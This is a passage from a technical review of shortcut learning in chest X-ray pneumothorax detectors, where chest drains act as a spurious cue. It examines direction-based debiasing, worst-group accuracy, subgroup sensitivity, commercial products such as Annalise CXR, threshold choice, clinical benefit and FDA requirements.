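2. A language-model agent, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each pattern highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. One version of the prompt asked about tubes and lines, and another about any cue that is not evidence of pneumothorax.
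3. The patterns that scored 8 or more, 24 for the first prompt and 38 for the second, served as a detector. Within each diagnosis, the researchers paired the 40% of images in which these patterns were strongest with the 40% in which they were weakest.
4. The average difference across the 240 pairs gave one direction, and the main ways in which the pairs varied gave up to seven more.

The agent found drains with both prompts. With the broader one, it also found electrocardiogram leads, printed text and black image borders. With several directions, some penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data. The agent accounts for only part of this result, because eight directions also worked better than one when the pairs came from drain labels. A single direction may not capture a drain, which can enter on either side and at different angles.

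The experiment relied on drain labels from outside its main training set. The pairs came from 600 additional images, 150 from each group, which the researchers had balanced using drain labels. The agent never saw the labels, but 300 of these images belonged to minority groups. In the main training set, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, so there were no undrained cases of pneumothorax to use in pairs. The researchers also chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 labelled validation images.

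The test set had only 25 images per group. A score of 56% is 14 correct answers out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 73%, and the gap between ordinary and balanced training is fewer than six patients. Taking the worst of four small groups also lowers the score. A classifier with a true accuracy of 65% in every group would have an average worst-group score of only about 55%. A result slightly above the balanced one is therefore weak evidence that the method is better than balancing. A frozen encoder is also an easy case, because a network still in training can move information about the drain to a different direction.

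### Cost and overlapping cues

| Method | What people must supply | Problem when cues overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the disease | About 45 clicks per positive image | Cues on top of the disease stay inside the outline |
| Detect the drain separately | A drain label for each training image | Each further cue needs its own label |
| Penalise attention | The cue's location, by hand or by a rule | The penalty also covers any disease under the cue |
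| Edit the image | Cue labels, and sometimes two masks per image | Removing the cue may change the disease |
| Penalise a direction | Cue labels for a few hundred images | Disease features along the same direction lose influence |

Apart from the time spent finding minority images, penalising a direction seems to take the least labelling time, since 600 drain labels take ten minutes at one second each. If 11% of patients without a pneumothorax have a drain, as in SIIM-ACR, finding 150 of those with a drain means checking about 1,340 images. Outlines are the safer choice for a collection with no minority images, because they don't depend on knowing the cue or on having patients with the cue but not the disease, or the reverse.

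Hospital image style affects the disease area as well as the background, so an outline can't separate the style from the disease. Saab and colleagues list such image-wide differences as a weakness of their approach. A direction can represent these differences, and several directions can represent several cues. But a cue's direction may also carry information about the disease. If v is calculated from images in which one hospital had sicker patients, the difference in average features will include the signs of their illness, and the penalty will suppress those too. Fel and colleagues avoided this by balancing the diagnosis before they calculated the direction for drains.

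## Do better worst-group scores help patients?

The case for group-robust training rests on a chain of reasoning from the benchmark to the bedside, with four premises:

1. The groups in the test match the patients for whom a mistake matters most.
2. A gain measured on one collection carries over to other hospitals.
3. The gain remains after a hospital has chosen the threshold at which the software raises an alarm.
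4. Better alarms change what doctors do, and patients are better off for it.

A method can satisfy the first three and still not help patients, for example if doctors would have found the same cases just as quickly without it.

### How the mix of patients changes a score

Suppose that a classifier detects 97% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain and 50% in patients without one. These figures are illustrative, but they are close to what Li and colleagues measured for small pneumothoraces. If a share d of the pneumothorax patients have drains, then:

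Overall sensitivity = 0.97 × d + 0.50 × (1 − d)

When 74% of pneumothorax patients have drains, as in SIIM-ACR, the classifier detects about 85% of all cases. In an emergency department where only 10% of pneumothorax patients have drains, it detects about 55%. A department that had seen only the first figure would expect the classifier to miss about 15 of every 100 cases, but it would miss about 45. Rudolph and colleagues saw this effect with CheXNet, which performed notably better as the share of drained cases rose.

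Now suppose that a group-robustness method lowers the first sensitivity to 90% and raises the second to 70%.

| Pneumothorax patients with a drain | Original classifier | After robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 55% | 72% |
| None | 50% | 70% |

A test with the SIIM-ACR mix would show no benefit, even though the emergency department would find 17 more cases in every 100. The first premise is therefore well supported for missed pneumothoraces, because patients without drains are the ones who need the software, and only a separate score for that group shows the improvement.

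Worst-group accuracy is a less reliable guide, because it also covers patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. If the classifier raised false alarms for 60% of those patients, its worst-group accuracy would be 40%. Finding more pneumothoraces in patients without drains would not change that score. A method that only reduced the false alarms could raise it to 50% without finding any more pneumothoraces. How much those false alarms matter depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. A hospital that wants warnings only about untreated patients could suppress them.

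Grouping patients by whether they have a drain also doesn't account for how serious each case is. For *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (2018), Taylor, Mielke and Mongan had radiologists grade 13,292 X-rays by the size of the pneumothorax. One of their networks detected 88% of the large ones, 78% of the moderate ones and 28% of the small ones. A rise in detection from 50% to 70% among undrained patients could come from finding more large pneumothoraces that threaten life or more small ones that doctors would only watch.

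Many test sets are too small to settle such questions. Kina and Petersen's test sets have 25 images per group, so a rise from 52% to 72% is a difference of five patients.

### A commercial system that works without drains

Seah and colleagues provide the best evidence that a pneumothorax detector can do well on undrained patients without any group-robustness method. They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Three thoracic radiologists labelled the test set of 2,557 X-ray studies, which came from Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR. They separately recorded tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which the trapped air pushes the structures in the middle of the chest towards the other side.

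| Patients tested | Simple pneumothorax: cases | AUC | Tension pneumothorax: cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

The researchers had decided that an AUC difference of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and the system's difference without drains was far smaller. They credit its detailed training labels, noting that the largest drop was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup tested that was not among the 124 findings. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, air is harder to see when a patient is lying down. They also did not compare the system with a network trained without drain labels.

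Annalise.ai, which makes the system, funded the study, and nine of the 11 authors were employed by the company or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, who first described the drain problem, was one of the other two. The test patients were new to the system but came from the same population as the training patients, so the study can't show how well the system would work at an unfamiliar hospital. It also reports only AUCs, which don't show how many cases the system misses at the threshold it uses in practice.

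To measure the AUC without drains, Seah and colleagues removed every study with a drain, including about 180 that had no simple pneumothorax. The resulting AUC of 0.986 shows that the system recognised air without help from a drain, but not how it ranked undrained patients with a pneumothorax against drained patients without one. CheXNet did little better than guessing on that comparison. Those pairs make up only 3% of all pairs in the full test, so given the published counts, their AUC could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1 and still fit the overall AUC of 0.981.

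A later study of a related Annalise product suggests that chest drains can still cause false alarms. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*, Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022), three of whom worked for Annalise, analysed 985 X-rays from four American hospitals. Overall, the product had an AUC of 0.979, a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0%. Among patients with a chest drain, its specificity was below 50%, so it raised a false alarm for more than half of those who had no pneumothorax.

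Hillis and colleagues suggest that the model may be using the drain as a sign of pneumothorax, or may be reacting to a pneumothorax that has already resolved. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes among the linear objects that often cause false alarms, which suggests that a model could also mistake the edge of a tube for the edge of a lung. Some of the alarms may have been correct. Hillis's team had selected 500 X-rays whose original reports described a pneumothorax, but its radiologists, who saw only the X-rays, found one in 435 of all the images analysed.

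Detailed labels don't ensure good performance in every subgroup either. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Annalise CXR could tell whether a tube or catheter was in the right place. The AUC was lowest, at 0.79, for thin catheters inserted through a vein in the arm.

### Gains that do not travel

The second premise has had its largest test with groups defined by age, race and sex. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. They used six training methods, including ordinary training, group DRO and adversarial training. For most tasks, they measured a fairness gap:

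Fairness gap = share of sick patients missed in one group − share missed in the other

They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but a small fairness gap in Boston did not guarantee a small one elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the other collections. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion with groups by age, and −0.50 for pneumothorax with groups by sex and race.

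The researchers chose thresholds separately for each dataset, so an outdated threshold is unlikely to explain these failures. One network, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, had almost no gap between men and women there. Moving the network to a Boston hospital raised the share of ill patients it wrongly called healthy by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 points among men.

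These results apply only indirectly to drains. A fairness gap can shrink because the better-served group gets worse, which would not raise worst-group accuracy. A drain also looks much the same in any hospital, so a model that has learned to ignore drains may keep ignoring them at a new hospital more reliably than a model balanced for age or race stays balanced. But the patients who have drains, and the reasons they have them, vary between hospitals.

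Choosing a network whose features contained little information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes this information, did best among the methods. Müller and Berens found almost no benefit from removing information about sex once they had balanced the groups, but they tested only on images from the same collection. Removing such information may help more at a new hospital.

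*Deep Learning Systems for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2021) reports a more encouraging result for drains. The researchers trained a model on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert together, then tested it on images from six other institutions. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 at the six, compared with 0.93 on held-out images from the training collections. The AUC was 0.95 with a drain and 0.94 without, a much smaller gap than earlier studies had found for networks trained on the same two collections. Better test labels may partly explain the smaller gap, because two radiologists agreed on the diagnosis for each external image. If the study compared undrained patients only with each other, however, it misses the same kind of false alarms as the study by Seah and colleagues.

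### Choosing a method from a benchmark

A developer who wants robust training also has to choose a method, usually based on results from other people's data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the methods' rankings often differ between benchmarks. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of everyday photographs in different settings. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

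They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank the methods similarly. To measure similarity, they train one network in the ordinary way and another with group weights, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

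K = log [ P(correct labels | weighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network) ]

A high K means that the spurious cue accounts for much of the task's difficulty. CheXpert, the only medical collection among the eight main benchmarks, has a K of 1.35, close to the 1.32 of Waterbirds. This gives some support to using Waterbirds as a stand-in for X-rays, although a similar K doesn't guarantee that the same method will work best on both.

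On CheXpert, the best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.1%. A developer who picked the method with the best average over all benchmarks would have used group DRO and got 71.8%. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks would have led the developer to resampling, which got 74.2%, and using the benchmark with the closest K would have led to reweighting, which got 74.0%. The choice among these simple balancing methods made little difference, but worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 23 points across all the methods tested.

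Choosing the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of eight test datasets, which is modest evidence for the approach. The approach also requires group labels for the developer's own images. A developer with those labels could instead try a few methods directly, if the minority groups are large enough to compare the methods.

### Alarms when the disease is rare

Even a gain that carries over to a new hospital can disappear in the choice of threshold. Taylor and colleagues wanted software that would move urgent X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list, and they worried that radiologists would ignore it if most of its alarms were false. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on the share p of X-rays that show a pneumothorax:

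Positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Pneumothorax was fairly common in their test set. They calculated what would happen if it appeared in only 1% of X-rays.

| Network and cases counted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms correct at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-sensitivity, moderate and large | 84% | 90% | 7.8% |
| High-specificity, moderate and large | 80% | 97% | 21.2% |
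| High-sensitivity, small ones included | 55% | 90% | 5.3% |
| High-specificity, small ones included | 45% | 97% | 12.6% |

Raising specificity from 90% to 97% more than doubled the share of correct alarms in both pairs, even though the network found fewer cases. Still, with small pneumothoraces included, a radiologist would have to look at about eight flagged X-rays to find one pneumothorax.

A gain in the worst group therefore has to be judged together with the false alarms that come with it. Take 10,000 emergency X-rays, 100 of which show a pneumothorax, 10 of them with a drain. The illustrative classifiers from the start of the section would do as follows:

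| Classifier | Cases found | False alarms | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 97% specificity | 55 | 297 | 16% |
| Robust, 97% specificity | 72 | 297 | 20% |
| Robust, 90% specificity | 72 | 990 | 7% |

In the second row, the model finds 17 more patients with no additional false alarms. In the third, it raises about 40 more false alarms for each extra patient it finds, and the hospital might have got a similar result by lowering the original model's threshold. Both versions have the same sensitivity in the undrained group, so you can't tell from that figure alone which one adds false alarms.

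This trade-off is hard to escape, even for a marketed product. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested AI-Rad Companion on a cohort in which 2.0% of patients had a pneumothorax. Raising the confidence threshold for an alarm cut sensitivity from 70% to 30%, while the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23% to 30%. These figures are rough, because the sensitivities move in steps of exactly ten points, which suggests that the cohort had only about ten pneumothoraces.

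The AUC is a poor guide here, since it covers all thresholds while a hospital uses one. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out that a good AUC doesn't show whether error rates at the chosen threshold are similar across groups. The Annalise product, for example, had an AUC above 0.90 among patients with drains, but its specificity was below 50%. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, an AUC of 0.90 would allow a threshold with a sensitivity and specificity of about 82% each. So a separate threshold for patients with drains might remove many of the false alarms without retraining.

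### From an alarm to a treated patient

An alarm can help by revealing a pneumothorax that the doctor would have missed or by bringing forward a diagnosis that the doctor would have made later. Human readers had an average sensitivity of 83% to 86% in studies that Taylor and colleagues cite. If doctors miss 15% of the 90 undrained pneumothoraces in the emergency example, they miss about 13 or 14. A classifier with 50% sensitivity would catch about seven of these, and one with 70% would catch about nine.

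The robust classifier flags 18 more undrained cases than the original, but doctors would have missed only about three of them. The number would be smaller if the software and the doctors tend to miss the same faint air pockets. For the other 15, the benefit is an earlier diagnosis, and how much earlier depends on how long X-rays wait to be read. An earlier diagnosis can matter. Taylor and colleagues describe an intensive-care study in which patients whose pneumothorax was at first misdiagnosed stayed longer in intensive care and more often developed a tension pneumothorax. Misdiagnosis was also more likely when fewer doctors were on duty. Such a study can't rule out that the misdiagnosed patients were sicker to begin with.

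The benefit of AI help also depends on who reads the X-ray. In *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, it raised non-radiologists' AUC for pneumothorax from 0.846 to 0.974. Radiology residents were already at 0.973 and rose to 0.990, a difference that could be due to chance. The study measured how well people read images and did not measure what happened to patients.

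Trials that could show an effect on care have begun to appear. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* (2025) is the protocol for a trial of alerts for misplaced tubes and pneumothorax in emergency and critical care. The trial is cluster randomised, meaning that it assigns whole units rather than single patients to a treatment. A positive result would support using the alerts but not robust training, because the trial doesn't compare a robust model with an ordinary one. No published prospective study appears to have made that comparison, so the fourth premise remains untested.

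### Robust training and simpler steps

Photographing a mole before drawing on it is easier than retraining the network to ignore the ink. Training methods that used cue labels undid only part of the damage that ink caused on the Heidelberg lesions. An unmarked photograph avoids that damage entirely and requires neither cue labels nor access to the network. A clinic can likewise leave the scale bar out of the picture it gives to the software. This doesn't help with old photographs, or with pictures that arrive from other clinics already marked.

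Doctors can't remove a drain just for an X-ray, so drains call for other measures. One is to collect more X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. Taylor and colleagues counted X-rays with only a trace of air as negative, mainly to get more negative images with a drain. They hoped this would stop the network from using the drain as a substitute for pneumothorax. Their high-specificity network raised false alarms on 4% of the trace images and 3% of the other negatives, but they didn't report results separately for images with and without a drain, so it is unclear how well the idea worked.

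Makers could also report results by subgroup at the product's threshold. Hospitals would then know where to be careful, although the model itself would be no better. This takes little extra work once radiologists have marked the drains in the test set. Recent external validations of marketed skin-cancer software do not appear to report separate results for images with and without ink or rulers, so the Heidelberg studies of 2019 and 2021 remain the main evidence.

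Local testing directly addresses the second premise. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested a product in two countries without adjusting its threshold. Pneumothorax was among the findings the product detected best, but performance varied between centres. The paper recommends that hospitals validate such a system locally before routine use and monitor it afterwards.

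Measuring sensitivity in patients without a drain requires many X-rays. If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax and 90% of those patients have no drain, a hospital needs about 11,000 X-rays to collect 100 undrained cases. Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of nine points either way. Hillis and colleagues collected cases faster by searching the reports for positive cases and adding the next negative X-ray from the same machine. This search leaves out any pneumothorax that the original radiologist missed, and the software is most needed for those cases.

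Robust training is most useful when nobody can remove the cue from the image and the network has learned too little about the disease for a new threshold to help. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it, so the maker has to do this training.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such software before makers can sell it. By 2022 it had cleared several pneumothorax products, all for triage. Hillis and colleagues aimed for an AUC above 0.95, based on FDA benchmarks. *Utilizing ChatGPT for Curriculum Learning* describes a similar goal for many FDA-approved devices, along with sensitivity and specificity above 80%. A product can meet all three targets overall and still fail badly in one group. The Annalise triage product, which the FDA cleared, had a specificity of 92% overall but below 50% in patients with drains.

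When the FDA created a device class for radiological triage software in 2018, it required test sets to include enough cases from important cohorts to estimate performance in each. It gave subsets defined by "clinically relevant confounders" as an example. A chest drain seems to fit that description, but the rule doesn't mention drains, set a minimum score for any subgroup or require a worst-group score.

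Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the maker's own assessment. They argue that regulators should also consider how products perform after hospitals start using them, including whether fairness gets worse. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, under the FUTURE-AI guideline developers should report subgroup performance and monitor their products across diverse populations, but professional guidelines like this one are not law.

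Even without stricter rules, a hospital can ask the maker of a pneumothorax detector, before buying it, for the sensitivity and specificity at the product's own threshold, reported separately for patients with and without a chest drain. It should also ask how many patients each of these four numbers is based on.
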